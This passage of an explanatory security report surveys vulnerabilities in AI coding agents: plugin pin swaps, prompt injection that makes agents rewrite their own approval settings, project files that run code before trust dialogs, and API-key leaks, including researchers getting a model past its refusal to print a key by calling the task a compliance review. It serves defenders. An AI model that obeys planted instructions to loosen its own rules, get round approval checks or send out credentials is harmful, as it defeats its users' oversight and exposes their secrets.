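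Since version 2026.2.26, OpenClaw has locked the command's details at the moment of approval, in an execution plan that cannot be changed afterwards and that holds the arguments in resolved form. Checking the path again just before the command starts would only have shortened the gap between approval and execution. In *OpenClaw < 2026.2.26*, the security company VulnCheck, which assigned the flaw the identifier CVE-2026-27545, classes it as a check-to-use gap (CWE-367) and gives it a medium score of 6.9. The attacker must already have some access to the machine, at least enough to change a link in the path.

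### Plugin4Shell

Plugins are add-ons that give an agent new tools or instructions, and users install them from online marketplaces. A plugin's owner can change its code at any time, so marketplaces "pin" each plugin to a version that somebody has reviewed. The pin is a commit hash, a 40-character string that identifies one snapshot of the code in Git. Different code has a different hash, so the pin should prevent anyone from replacing the reviewed code unnoticed.

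*Plugin4Shell*, published by the agent security company AIR on 17 September 2026, describes how the pin failed in Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI. All four requested the pinned version from Git, but none checked that they had received it. Git looks up a version by its identifier, and whoever controlled a plugin's repository, the store of its code and history, could make that lookup lead to different code. The tool then installed that code but reported that it had installed the pinned version. The flaw in Gemini CLI was at a different step but had the same result.

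The developers had assumed that if a request for a version succeeds, the right version has arrived. Constantin (2026), in *Plugin4Shell*, gives a one-line fix that reads the hash of what is on the disk and stops if it differs from the pin. Anthropic fixed the flaw in Claude Code 2.1.179 and OpenAI in Codex 0.146.0, while Copilot and Gemini CLI had no fix in September. A marketplace can't fix the flaw by itself, because the agent tool does the lookup on the user's machine.

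AIR calls the attack "zero-click" because of automatic updates. Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched* explains that Claude Code and Codex update plugins in the background by default, using the same faulty step. When a marketplace moved the pin to a newer version, the swap could therefore reach people who had installed the plugin long before, without any further action from them.

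An attacker first needs control of a plugin that people use. One way is to publish a useful plugin and turn it malicious later. AIR showed in earlier research that its own plugin could spread to more than 26,000 agents. Another way is to take over someone else's repository. AIR counts 925 hijacked skills (packaged instructions for agents), affecting 134,000 agents. These figures show that gaining such control is feasible, although they come from AIR, which sells a vetted marketplace and says its customers are unaffected.

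AIR's headline figure, "millions of agents affected", is harder to accept. IlSoftware.it's *Plugin4Shell, falla zero-click negli agenti AI* includes GitHub's reply that its own hosting platform blocks the attack. The researchers answered that Copilot also installs plugins from other hosts. If both are right, the flaw exposed only plugins stored outside GitHub in three of the four tools. AIR accepts that GitHub blocks the attack, but adds that this doesn't protect Gemini CLI.

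A version pin that works correctly still covers only the packages it names, so a pinned server's dependencies, the other packages it needs to work, can change. Help Net Security's *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think* (2026) describes a workstation at the network security company Corelight where an administrator had set up an MCP server to run one fixed release. Over five weeks, the server ran with 15 different sets of dependencies, although its configuration didn't change. Of its 69 packages, 23 changed version, including the one that handles cryptography.

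This happened because the program that launched the server fetched the pinned release but skipped the project's lock file, which lists exact versions and hashes for all its dependencies. Each time the program rebuilt the server's environment, it chose versions of about 60 packages again from a public registry. Nobody attacked this server, and the behaviour has no CVE. But the MCP servers on that workstation connected to 11 management systems, including the firewall, so a malicious release of any one package could have run with that access. James Lagermann of Corelight found the same weakness in the recommended installation of 23 of the 35 MCP servers the company reviewed.

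Corelight then froze five servers, installing each once from its lock file and turning off update checks. Over two weeks it started them 457 times, and the installed packages never differed from the original list. But frozen packages go out of date. When the team froze one community server, 40 of its packages, including some relevant to security, were already older than the versions the launcher would have fetched that day. Anyone who freezes a server has to track its updates by hand.

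### Agents that can edit their own rules

An agent tool usually keeps its rules in a settings file. Many users let a coding agent edit files in the project without asking, so if the settings file is in the project, the agent can change its own rules. An attacker who controls the model's text through prompt injection can then have the agent loosen the rules and run a command that the old rules would have stopped.

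Vendors usually respond by always requiring the user's consent for changes to certain files. Claude Code does this for the folder that holds its settings and saved allow rules. Two of its flaws mentioned earlier, CVE-2026-25722 and CVE-2026-25723, made it possible to bypass this protection, the first by changing folders.

Changing folders causes trouble because the same short file name refers to different files in different folders. `settings.json` may be unimportant in the project's main folder but contain the tool's own rules one folder down. A check that compares names with a list of protected paths has to account for the folder a command will be in when it writes.

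Cursor's MCP settings contain commands that Cursor will run, but Cursor had protected them incompletely. SecurityWeek attributes CVE-2025-54135, which scored 8.6, to Cursor not requiring approval when the agent created a sensitive MCP file. An attacker could use prompt injection to get the model to write a new settings file that listed the attacker's command as an MCP server. NSFOCUS's *Cursor Remote Code Execution Vulnerability (CVE-2025-54135)* adds that the attack worked when the file didn't exist yet, and that Cursor ran the planted command immediately if the user had switched on its automatic mode. The developers had evidently not thought of a new file as a change to the settings. Tenable's *CVE-2025-54135, CVE-2025-54136* gives 1.3.9 as the fixed version.

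This flaw and the one Check Point found involved the same file. Cursor 1.3 protected users against a colleague who swapped an approved command, but not yet against an agent that wrote the file itself.

CVE-2025-53773, a flaw in GitHub Copilot, involved the settings of the code editor the agent runs in. Code editors start helper programs, for example to check a file for errors, and a settings file in the project can determine which program the editor uses. The Hacker News' *Researchers Uncover 30+ Flaws in AI Coding Tools Enabling Data Theft* (2025) describes how a planted instruction could make the agent change such a setting to the path of a malicious file. The editor would later start that file as if it were its own helper. Command checks would not catch this, because the agent only edited a settings file and ran no command.

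The researcher Ari Marzouk, who collected this and more than 30 related flaws under the name IDEsaster, traces them to AI coding toolmakers' assumption that the editor's features are "inherently safe because they've been there for years." That was reasonable before agents, when only the user could change the settings, but an agent that edits files on its own can also run a program by changing a settings file. The attack requires that the agent can write files without approval, so people who review each edit have a chance to catch it if they know what the setting does.

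Cursor had the same weakness (CVE-2025-54130), as did the coding agent Roo Code and the editor Zed, which have their own CVEs. Anthropic added a security warning to Claude Code. Copilot, Cursor and Roo Code each needed another CVE because workspace files can override the same settings. Developers therefore have to protect every file that can change those settings.

That list keeps growing, and some of the files on it belong to other programs. Before version 2.5, Cursor let an agent write to a project's Git settings, including hooks, which are scripts Git runs automatically at certain moments. According to VulDB, a vulnerability database, a hook written by the agent would run outside Cursor's sandbox the next time Git triggered it (CVE-2026-26268). AWS's *CVE-2026-10591* (2026) describes a similar problem in Kiro, Amazon's code editor with a built-in agent. Before version 0.11, Kiro's agent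 could write to a file of tasks that the editor may run when someone opens the folder.

Cursor Desktop supported Claude Code's hooks, which are commands that a project can define in its settings to run automatically. Exploit Intel's *CVE-2026-48124* explains that before version 3.0.0, Cursor ran these hooks without asking for separate approval. An agent could create the settings file during one turn, and Cursor would run the commands in it when the turn ended. A list of Cursor's own sensitive files would not have included this file, because it was in Claude Code's folder.

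### The settings call in OpenClaw

OpenClaw gives the model a tool for managing the gateway, the central process that runs the agent. Mondoo's *Agentic Consent Bypass* (2026) describes how the agent could use the tool's `config.patch` function, which changes settings, to switch off command approval without editing a file and without the user noticing. The flaw has a severity score of 8.2 and affected versions up to 2026.3.24. OpenClaw fixed it in version 2026.3.28.

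Even if the user chose the strictest approval mode and read every prompt, a model that can change the mode can run its next command without asking for approval.

Even after that fix, the function's guard, meant to stop the model from changing settings that only the owner should control, left out several of them. GitLab's *GHSA-7jm2-g593-4qrc* (2026) lists sandbox policy, the choice of active plugins, the configuration of MCP servers and the gateway's own authentication, among others. A model influenced by prompt injection could change these permanently if it had access to the tool, which OpenClaw reserves for the owner's sessions. GitLab stresses that the flaw doesn't let a stranger break into the gateway from outside, and rates it as medium. OSV's *GHSA-7jm2-g593-4qrc* (2026) gives version 2026.4.20 as the fix.

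A third notice followed in early May. OSV's *GHSA-cwj3-vqpp-pmxr* (2026) explains that the guard relied on a denylist of protected settings, which the developers maintained by hand and had not extended as fast as OpenClaw gained new settings. According to PT Security's *PT-2026-41408*, the settings the model could still change included those for running commands, forwarding credentials and the owner's policies. The model's changes could survive a restart.

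In version 2026.4.23 the developers replaced the denylist with an allowlist of settings that the agent may change. The agent can't change any setting that isn't on the list, including ones added later. Anthropic had made the same switch for Claude Code's read-only commands, but the method suits settings better because a setting has one fixed name. A shell command can be written in many ways, which makes it much easier for an attacker to disguise.

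## How can opening a project run code before anyone agrees?

Many agent tools read settings from the project itself, so an attacker can write those settings in advance and wait for someone to open the project. The attacker doesn't need prompt injection to make the model edit a settings file, because the harness can act on the settings before the model receives any text.

### Why projects carry settings for agent tools

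Claude Code's project configuration file is named `.claude/settings.json`. Donenfeld and Vanunu (2026) explain in *Caught in the Hook* that such files suit teams because new members automatically get the same settings as their colleagues.

Some of these settings, including MCP server entries and hooks, start programs. Claude Code runs hooks at set moments, such as the start of a session or just after a file edit. A team might use a hook to format every file the agent changes. The harness runs it every time, regardless of the model's output, so the team can rely on it.

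Anyone who can change the project's files can change these commands. An attacker could add them to a pull request (a proposed change that the maintainers review), publish a useful-looking project as bait, or take over an account inside a company. Donenfeld and Vanunu add that reviewers tend to assume configuration files only describe a project, and check them less carefully than code.

Attackers already use this method. Datadog Security Labs' *Before the first prompt* (2026) mentions three malicious packages on npm, the main registry for JavaScript code, that installed Claude Code hooks, which ran whenever someone reopened an affected project. In another campaign, fake recruiters persuaded developers to download and trust malicious projects, and the editor Visual Studio Code then ran tasks defined in those projects.

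### The hooks flaw and CVE-2025-59536

When Claude Code starts in a new folder, a dialog asks whether the user trusts the files there. Donenfeld and Vanunu of Check Point found two ways for a project's commands to run without the user's informed agreement. Anthropic fixed these flaws in August and September 2025.

To test hooks, the researchers wrote one that opened the calculator at the start of a session, as a harmless stand-in for any other command. The trust dialog mentioned that Claude Code might execute files "with your permission". Claude Code normally prompts for permission before each command, so they expected another prompt. When they chose "Yes, proceed", the calculator opened immediately.

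The hook ran only after the user had agreed, so the fault was in the warning's wording. GitLab's *GHSA-ph6w-f82w-28w6* (2025) reproduces the notice, in which Anthropic concedes that the warning didn't make clear that "Yes, proceed" let Claude Code execute files in the folder without further confirmation. Version 1.0.87 made the warning clearer, but hooks could still run after a "yes". The notice has a severity score of 8.8 and no CVE.

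The new dialog also warned that commands in `.mcp.json`, the project's list of MCP servers, might run. This made it harder to persuade a victim to accept, so the researchers looked for a way around the dialog. They found two settings that approve MCP servers automatically, one for every server in the project's list and one for servers specified by name. With either setting, new team members don't have to approve the same servers one by one. But Claude Code accepted both settings from the project's own settings file, so a single repository could both define a server and approve it.

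Claude Code read the settings and started the approved servers before waiting for the user's answer. In the test, the calculator appeared on top of the trust dialog, so refusing would have been too late to stop it.

GitLab's *CVE-2025-59536* (2025) attributes this vulnerability, CVE-2025-59536, to a bug in how Anthropic implemented the trust dialog. Since version 1.0.111, MCP servers can't start before the user has agreed, even if the project's settings approve them. The patch left the two settings in place, however. *TrustFall*, published in May 2026 by the AI security company Adversa AI, reports that a project could still approve its own servers, which then started as soon as the user accepted the trust dialog.

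Donenfeld and Vanunu found a third flaw in the same settings file, CVE-2026-21852, which exposed API keys.

### Other things that ran before the dialog

Claude Code collected information about a project before it showed the dialog, partly by running `git status`, which lists changed files. A project's local Git settings can name a helper program for this job, and Git starts that program itself. Nizry reports in *Arbitrary code execution and Claude Code CLI* that a malicious project could therefore run code when Claude Code ran `git status`.

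Version 2.0.34 stopped running `git status` before the dialog. In version 2.0.50, Nizry found five other Git commands that still ran early, and another Git setting that could make one of them start a program. Two of Claude Code's own settings, one that names a script that supplies an API key and one that was a type of hook, had the same effect. By version 2.0.71, in December 2025, Anthropic had made these steps wait until the user agreed. Microsoft had fixed the same Git weakness in Visual Studio Code about four years earlier, as had JetBrains in its editors.

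According to OSV's *GHSA-mmgp-wc2j-qcv7* (2026), a project could make Claude Code skip the trust dialog entirely by choosing a permission mode that skips approval prompts (CVE-2026-33068, fixed in version 2.1.53). Claude Code read the project's choice of mode before deciding whether to show the dialog.

CVE-2026-40068 involved Git worktrees, which let a programmer keep several versions of a project open in separate folders with one shared history. A small file in each worktree gives the location of the shared data. OSV's *GHSA-q5hj-mxqh-vv77* (2026) explains that Claude Code used this file to decide whether it already trusted a folder, without validating its contents. A hostile repository could point to a folder the victim had trusted earlier, and the repository's hooks would then run immediately. The attacker had to know or guess that folder's path. Anthropic fixed the flaw in version 2.1.84.

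On 1 September 2026 Manifold Security published eight Git-related flaws in seven command-line agents. *The repo someone sent you can run code before you read it* (Heaton, 2026) reports that the commands ran outside the agents' sandboxes and without an approval prompt. In Claude Code they ran before the user had accepted the trust dialog, and in Alibaba's Qwen Code before the user had logged in. *Opening the Folder Was the Exploit* (paddo, 2026) reports that the weakness had returned to Claude Code in June after an earlier fix, and one route was still open on the day of publication.

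Attacks that use Git settings are harder to deliver than hostile hooks. GitLab's *DeepSeek-Reasonix* (2026) notes that downloading a repository with Git in the usual way doesn't copy its local Git settings. The victim has to get the folder another way, such as the zip file or shared drive in Heaton's examples. Claude Code's settings file, which can define hooks, is an ordinary project file, so it comes with every copy.

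GitLab says the Git weakness keeps coming back because each agent tool runs Git in its own way and its developers tend to close only the route that caused their last incident. DeepSeek-Reasonix Studio, a desktop program for developers who work with AI agents, disabled four risky Git features. Another feature was mentioned in a source code comment but remained open, and GitLab's researchers used it to run a program when a developer viewed the changes to a file (CVE-2026-102437, fixed in version 2.21.0). The developers had in effect written a denylist, which could not be complete because the remaining setting has whatever name the project gives it.

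### Codex, OpenClaw, Amazon Q and Gemini CLI

Codex's command-line version normally reads its settings from a folder in the user's home directory, where a project can't put anything. But the environment variable `CODEX_HOME` can name a different folder, and Codex also loaded environment variables from a project's `.env` file. In *CVE-2025-61260*, Mill and Vanunu (2025) used a test project whose `.env` file pointed Codex to a settings folder inside the project. At startup, Codex read the list of MCP servers in that folder and ran their commands without asking the user.

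The developers had assumed that everything in Codex's settings folder came from the user. Version 0.23.0 stops `.env` files from redirecting Codex to a folder in the project. Check Point tested that version and confirmed that the fix works, so GCVE's *CVE-2025-61260* (2026), which lists 0.23.0 as vulnerable, is probably wrong.

In 2026 the same class of flaw appeared in other tools. OpenClaw loaded plugins from a subfolder of whatever project it was running in, without any installation step. GitLab's *CVE-2026-32920* (2026) gives the flaw a score of 8.4 and reports that a hostile plugin ran as soon as the user started OpenClaw in the downloaded folder. Since version 2026.3.12, OpenClaw has loaded such plugins only if the user has explicitly trusted them, according to Wiz's *GHSA-99qw-6mr3-36qr*. Mascellino's *Cursor Security Bug Allowed Repositories to Execute Commands Pre Trust* (2026) reports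 a similar flaw in Cursor, which the company fixed in three days.

Amazon Q Developer started the MCP servers that a project listed. Wiz's *MCP Auto-Execution* reports that these servers inherited the user's environment variables, including any credentials for Amazon's cloud. In Wiz's test, a server from a malicious project used the developer's active cloud session. Wiz says the servers started without asking for consent, even in untrusted folders, but AWS states that the attack works only if the user trusts the workspace when prompted. By AWS's account, the flaw resembles the hooks flaw in Claude Code, where people agreed without knowing what would start, while Wiz's account makes it closer to CVE-2025-59536. Version 1.65.0 of the shared language server component addresses the flaw under either account, because Amazon Q now asks users specifically about a project's MCP servers.

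Many projects use an agent to review each pull request automatically. When Gemini CLI, which Google has since deprecated, ran unattended like this, it automatically trusted the project's folder and loaded its settings and environment variables. Anyone able to submit a pull request could therefore supply settings that ran code on the machine doing the review. The advisory, which also covers the "yolo" flaw, has the maximum score of 10.0 on OSV. MITRE's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in Gemini CLI CI/CD Workflows* (2026) lists it as CVE-2026-12537. From version 0.39.1, the owner of the workflow has to mark the folder as trusted before Gemini CLI loads these settings. Google warned that some automated workflows would lose their settings until their owners did so.

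### A login page that ran a command

A hostile project supplies its commands as files. In CVE-2025-6514, a hostile server supplied one over the network.

Many agent tools could at first connect only to MCP servers on the user's own computer. A small program called mcp-remote runs locally and passes messages between such a tool and a server elsewhere. The user adds one line to the tool's settings with the server's address. JFrog's *Critical RCE Vulnerability in mcp-remote* (2025) traces what happens next:

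1. mcp-remote contacts the server, which replies that the user has to log in.
2. mcp-remote asks the server where its login page is.
3. The server sends back an address, and mcp-remote tries to open it in the user's browser.

Versions 0.0.5 to 0.1.15 opened whatever address the server sent, and an address can point to a program on the user's disk as well as to a web page. The problem was worse on Windows, where the library that opened the browser placed the address inside a command for PowerShell, the Windows shell, and PowerShell ran any command embedded in it. The same feature, command substitution, defeated Cursor's allowlist, but no command check was involved here. JFrog's researchers eventually gained full control over the command on Windows. On macOS and Linux, where the library didn't use a shell, they could start existing programs but had little control over the options.

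The flaw has a score of 9.6. The user had to connect to a hostile or hijacked server, but didn't have to enter a password or approve anything. If the server's address began with `http` instead of the encrypted `https`, an attacker on the same local network could also intercept the connection and send the malicious address.

Version 0.1.16 fixes the flaw. JFrog doesn't describe the new code, but its tests show that the client has to check the address and also keep the shell from interpreting it. Accepting only web addresses would not have been enough, because the researchers also got PowerShell to run a program named inside an otherwise ordinary web address.

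Someone who connects to a server expects it to send data, possibly bad data. Letting the server choose a program to run is a much greater risk.

### What does "I trust this folder" cover?

Vendors often answer reports about project settings by saying that the developer accepted the risk. According to Adversa AI, Anthropic treats the trust dialog as the security boundary for all of a project's settings, so a user who accepts it consents to everything in them. By that standard, CVE-2025-59536 was a vulnerability because code ran before the dialog. Anthropic declined Adversa's report because the code in it ran after the user accepted.

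The argument has some merit. Most people who open a project in a coding agent mean to work on it, and they will eventually run its tests or its installation script, either of which can do anything their account can do. With more prompts, people would also approve more of them without reading. According to *Approve Once, Exploit Forever*, by the security company Mindgard, OpenAI raised this objection when it declined a report about project settings that change after a user has trusted the folder. Mindgard replied that such settings rarely change, so there would be few extra prompts.

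But a programmer can read a stranger's source code in a plain text editor at almost no risk, and people read code to decide whether to run it. Heaton warns against the common habit of pointing an agent at an unfamiliar project to find out what it does. Someone who does this has to answer the trust question before having any basis for an answer, and a single "yes" covers both reading the code and running it.

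Refusing the trust prompt is seldom practical, because the agent then typically falls back to a limited read-only mode or doesn't work as expected, according to Mindgard. Anthropic also pointed to the trust prompt when it declined a report on Claude Desktop by Gal Weizman of Forever Security. In Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* (2026), Weizman said that everyone accepts because refusing is impractical, and that the prompt "provides zero protection to the user". That goes too far, since a clear prompt can still warn someone who has doubts about a project, but he is right that people accept when that is the only useful choice.

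The information in the prompt also varies. Adversa compared the command-line versions of four tools. All four preselect the accepting answer and start a project's MCP servers once the user accepts.

| Tool | Does the prompt mention MCP servers? | Does it list them? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | No | No |
| Copilot CLI | No | No |
| Cursor CLI | Yes | No |
| Gemini CLI | Yes | Yes |

Claude Code's earlier dialog warned that the project's MCP file could run code, and it let the user trust the folder but leave its servers off. Version 2.1 replaced it with "Quick safety check: Is this a project you created or one you trust?" The new text mentions that Claude Code will be able to "read, edit, and execute files here", but an MCP server can also reach files outside the folder, such as the keys a developer uses to log in to other machines.

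This weakens Anthropic's position, since it published the hooks flaw as a vulnerability in 2025 because the warning was unclear. If consent makes the difference, the wording of the warning matters as much as the order of events. Anthropic also treats a project that asks to switch off approval prompts more strictly, with Claude Code showing a separate red warning that has "No, exit" preselected. When Adversa pointed out the difference, Anthropic replied that the two settings affect different surfaces and that the red warning is an additional layer of defence.

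The vendors' defence is reasonable for a developer who has decided to run the project and understands the trust dialog. It doesn't help someone who only wanted to read the code, and it can't apply when the code runs before the user answers. It also doesn't work for unattended runs. Adversa reports that Claude Code shows no trust dialog when it runs without a terminal session, as in Anthropic's official GitHub Action, so nobody is asked to consent.

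Codex now requires users to review hooks separately from the trust prompt. According to Datadog Security Labs, since version 0.129.0 it has stored a hash of each hook's exact definition and skipped the hook until the user has reviewed it, except for hooks in settings that an organisation manages. If the definition changes, the user has to review it again. The hash doesn't cover scripts that the hook starts, and in Datadog's tests a project's MCP servers still started after the trust prompt alone. In Claude Code, Datadog got code to run through the project's environment settings, without any hook.

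Datadog therefore advises developers to treat trusting a project "like running its setup script" and to open unfamiliar projects in a disposable environment that holds no sensitive credentials.

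## How do API keys leak from agent tools?

If a hostile project's code runs, it can also steal the user's API keys, but attackers often don't need to run any code. Researchers have found keys leaking through an agent tool's requests to the model's provider, the files it passes to the model, its logs, and the commands it saves when a user approves them.

### A project that redirected the key

Encryption protects an API key on its way to the model's provider, but the server that receives the key can read it. If Claude Code sends the key to an attacker's server instead, the attacker can read it.

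An environment variable, `ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL`, sets that address. Donenfeld and Vanunu, the Check Point researchers who found the hooks flaw, noticed that a project's settings file could change it. They first used the setting to send Claude Code's requests to a program on their own machine that recorded web traffic. When they started Claude Code, it sent requests before they had answered the trust dialog. The requests seemed to prepare the session, since they contained file names and recent commit messages (the notes programmers attach to saved changes). Every request also contained the researchers' full API key.

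An attacker could put the same setting in a public project, pointing to their own server. When a victim downloaded the project and started Claude Code in it, the tool would send their key to that server before they answered the trust question, even if they then refused. The attack needed no planted instruction for the model and no shell command, so a command check could not have caught it.

Check Point reported the flaw, CVE-2026-21852, on 28 October 2025, and Anthropic fixed it two months later. NVD's *CVE-2026-21852* lists 2.0.65 as the first safe version. Claude Code now makes no API requests until the user accepts the trust dialog. As Donenfeld and Vanunu describe it, the fix delays the requests but still lets the project choose where they go. Someone who accepts a hostile project's dialog would presumably still send the key to the server the project chose. Anthropic also treats acceptance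 of the trust dialog as the security boundary for hooks and MCP servers.

GitHub, which assigned the CVE, scored the flaw 5.3 under CVSS 4.0 and rated the loss of confidentiality as low. The 7.5 that Rashidi reports probably comes from an older version of CVSS. The low rating is hard to defend, because Check Point's tests showed that a stolen key can give access to a whole team's files.

### OpenClaw's gateway token

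In OpenClaw, the most valuable secret is the gateway token. Anyone who presents it to the gateway can give the agent orders and change its settings. Users manage the gateway through a web page called the Control UI, which stores a copy of the token.

According to NVD's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026), OpenClaw before version 2026.1.29 took the gateway's address from the query string, the part of a web address that follows the question mark. It then connected to that address without prompting and sent the token. GitLab's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026) explains how an attacker could use this:

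1. The attacker makes a link that opens the victim's Control UI but names the attacker's server as the gateway.
2. The victim clicks the link or visits a malicious site that uses it.
3. The Control UI connects to the attacker's server as soon as it loads, and includes the token in its first message.
4. The attacker uses the token to connect to the victim's real gateway, loosens the sandbox and the rules for tools, and runs commands.

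Many people set their gateway to accept connections only from the same machine, which normally keeps strangers out. That setting didn't help here, because the victim's own browser made the outgoing connection. The Hacker News' *OpenClaw Bug Enables One-Click Remote Code Execution via Malicious Link* (2026) reports that the flaw has a severity score of 8.8 and that OpenClaw released the fix on 30 January 2026. CISA's assessment, reproduced in GCVE's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026), records a proof of concept and a "total" technical impact, meaning that an attacker can gain full control.

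Li, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *ASTELD*, call this flaw "ClawJacked" and describe it as cross-site WebSocket hijacking, in which a hostile web page opens a connection to a service that the visitor is allowed to use. The CVE record describes a connection in the other direction, from the victim's page to the attacker. A gateway can stop hijacking by checking which web page an incoming connection comes from, but that check would not have kept the Control UI from giving its token away.

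In February OpenClaw fixed a similar flaw in which the model supplied the address. GitLab's *CVE-2026-26322* (2026) says that the tool the model uses to manage the gateway accepted an address "without sufficient restrictions", so OpenClaw could try to connect to targets that someone else chose. The notice's description doesn't mention a token, but Suwansathit and colleagues found in the source code that the gateway client authenticates while it sets up a connection, so the attempt alone sends the token to the target. An attacker could therefore use prompt injection to get the token without the agent running any commands.

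The patched tool builds a list of permitted addresses each time it runs. The list contains the local machine's addresses with the configured port and, if the owner has set one, a remote gateway. For any other address, the tool returns an error before connecting. OpenClaw's code for outgoing messages had the same weakness, and the developers made it ignore any address the caller supplies. These changes protect better than Claude Code's fix because they restrict where the secret can go and don't depend on anyone's consent.

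Suwansathit and colleagues also found that, until another patch, anyone who stole the token could call a function that rewrote OpenClaw's approval rules and add any program to the allowlist. The next command the agent ran could then be the attacker's. The researchers consider each of the developers' assumptions reasonable for a harmless setting, but together those assumptions gave an attacker a path from the model's text to a command on the user's machine.

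### Permitted steps that add up to a leak

In other cases, the tool sends its own key only where it should, but the agent reads a secret and sends it off the machine through a permitted action.

Claude Code versions before 1.0.4 had an overly broad list of safe commands, which run without the user's approval. This vulnerability, CVE-2025-55284, allowed a planted instruction to leak API keys. For example, the instruction could make the model propose a command that prints the project's `.env` file, which Claude Code would run without asking because the command only reads data. The model could then propose a second command that sends the output to a server, and the list was broad enough to allow that too. According to GitLab, the user would not see a prompt.

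GitLab's notice doesn't name the commands, but many programs that seem only to read data can also send it. For example, a program that looks up a website's address has to send the website's name to a server. If an attacker runs that server and the name contains part of a password, the attacker can read that part. A developer who sorts commands by whether they change anything on the computer would probably call such a program safe.

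The leak came from the choice of commands on the list, so better parsing would not have prevented it. The notice nevertheless classes the flaw as command injection (CWE-78), which suggests a misread command. The severity score is 7.5 in GitLab's notice and 7.1 in OSV's *GHSA-x5gv-jw7f-j6xj* (2025), which use different versions of the scoring formula. Anthropic later forced all versions before 1.0.24 to update, so few if any vulnerable copies should remain in use.

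The code editor can also send the data out. The Hacker News' *Researchers Uncover 30+ Flaws in AI Coding Tools* (2025) describes an attack that uses JSON, a common text format for settings and data. A JSON file can name a schema, a second file that defines which entries are valid. If the schema is on the web, many editors download it automatically to check the JSON file for mistakes.

An attacker can plant an instruction that makes the agent read a sensitive file and then write a JSON file that points to a schema on the attacker's server. When the editor requests the schema, the request includes the stolen data. The agent only reads and writes files, and the editor makes the network request, so the agent doesn't need network permission. Cursor (CVE-2025-49150), Roo Code (CVE-2025-53097) and JetBrains' agent Junie (CVE-2025-58335) all had this flaw. GitHub Copilot and Kiro also had it but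 did not receive CVEs. Anthropic responded with a security warning in Claude Code.

### Keys in logs, settings files and stored data

Some keys leak because a program writes them somewhere that other people or programs can read. OpenClaw connects to each messaging service through an adapter, which needs a token to act as the user's bot. Suwansathit and colleagues count twelve advisories about adapters that either wrote credentials to logs or passed unsafe content to the agent. In one case, the Telegram adapter wrote its bot token to the debug log.

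When something breaks, people tend to switch on detailed debug logs and send them to whoever is helping, so a token in a log can easily end up in a public bug report. Suwansathit and colleagues blame the way OpenClaw grew, with developers writing each adapter separately and without a shared rule for handling credentials. As a result, a fix in one adapter did nothing for the others.

Claude Code's saved approvals have also leaked secrets. If a user picks "don't ask again" for a command that contains a secret, such as a database password, Claude Code saves the secret as part of a rule in the project's folder. Anyone who then publishes the whole project publishes the secret too. The Hacker News' *Claude Code's “Don't Ask Again” File Exposes Passwords and Keys* (2026) reports that the security company Apiiro found 2,539 credentials across 1,994 public GitHub repositories. An attacker can collect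 them just by searching GitHub.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Cursor Extension Flaw Exposes Developer API Keys* (2026) reports that the Cursor editor kept API keys and login tokens in a local database outside the operating system's protected storage. The security company LayerX found that any installed extension could read them, even one that asked for no special permissions. Cursor had not changed this by 28 April 2026.

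Cursor replied that users are responsible for deciding what they trust. Paz gives the argument behind that reply in *CursorJacking*, that any malicious program on the machine could also read other programs' data. That is largely true, and Claude Code's credentials file on Linux has the same weakness. But users who install a colour theme have no reason to think they are giving it their API keys, and protected storage exists to make such thefts harder.

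The most serious leak of this kind was in LangChain, a library for building agents. Programs often convert an object to text, a step called serialisation, so that they can save it and load it again later. LangChain marks the text of its own objects with a reserved label, `lc`, and uses the label to rebuild them when it loads the text. One kind of object stands for a secret. It contains only the name of an environment variable, and LangChain can fill in the value on loading, so the saved text never has to contain the key.

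LangChain's saving functions didn't allow for ordinary data that contained the label LangChain uses to mark its own objects. According to MITRE's *CVE-2025-68664* (2025), LangChain treated such data as one of its own objects when it loaded the saved text. An attacker who controlled part of the data, such as a field that a user fills in, could add a false "secret" that named an environment variable. On loading, LangChain would replace the false secret with the variable's value, which might be an API key.

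The attacker still needed a way to get the value out, such as a program that displayed the loaded data. Rebuilding certain objects could also trigger network requests, according to Cyata, the security company that found the flaw. The flaw was severe partly because LangChain read secrets from the environment by default. This is now off by default, according to the advisory reprinted in Corgea's *LangChain serialization injection vulnerability enables secret extraction in dumps/loads APIs*. That change may prove as useful as the repair to the saving functions, because it limits the damage if somebody finds another way to plant a false object.

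LangChain fixed the flaw in versions 0.3.81 and 1.2.5. OSV's *CVE-2025-68664* (2025) lists a severity score of 9.3. GitLab's *CVE-2025-68665* (2025) describes a similar flaw in LangChain's JavaScript version, where an attacker could read environment variables only if the developer had switched the option on.

### Automated runs that read strangers' text

GitHub Actions runs a project's automated jobs, called workflows, when something happens in its repository. GitHub starts a temporary machine, called a runner, for each job. Agents that sort bug reports or review pull requests run on this machine, with nobody there to answer an approval prompt. According to Microsoft (2026), the machine may hold secrets such as a GitHub token, cloud credentials, tokens for publishing packages and the API key for the model. On a public repository, almost anyone can open an issue (a bug report or request),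 and its text goes straight into the agent's context.

In January 2026, RyotaK, who also found the flaw in Claude Code's read-only commands, reported an attack on Anthropic's official GitHub Action. The Next Web's *A single GitHub issue could have hijacked Anthropic’s own Claude Code action* describes an issue that looked like an error message but contained instructions. The agent followed them, reading its own environment variables and writing them into the issue. The attacker could collect the variables there and use them to get a token with full write access to the repository.

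Anthropic's own repository for the action ran the same vulnerable workflow. An attacker who took over the repository could have changed code that thousands of other projects download. Anthropic patched the flaw within four days.

In April, Microsoft found another way to get the API key from Claude Code. Anthropic had expected strangers to try to influence the agent, so in workflows open to them, shell commands ran in a sandbox with the secrets removed from their environment. But the agent's file-reading tool ran inside Claude Code's own process, which needs the API key to work. On Linux, each running process has a file under `/proc` that lists the environment variables it started with. When the agent read this file for Claude Code's process, it got the key.

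The model is also likely to refuse to print something that looks like a key, and GitHub blanks out known key formats in logs and comments. Microsoft's researchers got past both safeguards by presenting the task as a compliance review and having the model print the key in an altered form. Anthropic fixed the flaw in version 2.1.128, six days after the report, with another denylist, which stops the file-reading tool from opening several files in `/proc`.

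Attackers are already testing this approach. Microsoft started its research after seeing prompt injection attempts in public repositories, some in comments that are hidden on the web page but still reach the model. In one case, an agent followed instructions in an issue disguised as a feature request and proposed a documentation site change that would have stolen visitors' login tokens. The target was a copy of a well-known project, and Microsoft thinks the attacker was using it for practice.

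### Novee's three rounds with Anthropic

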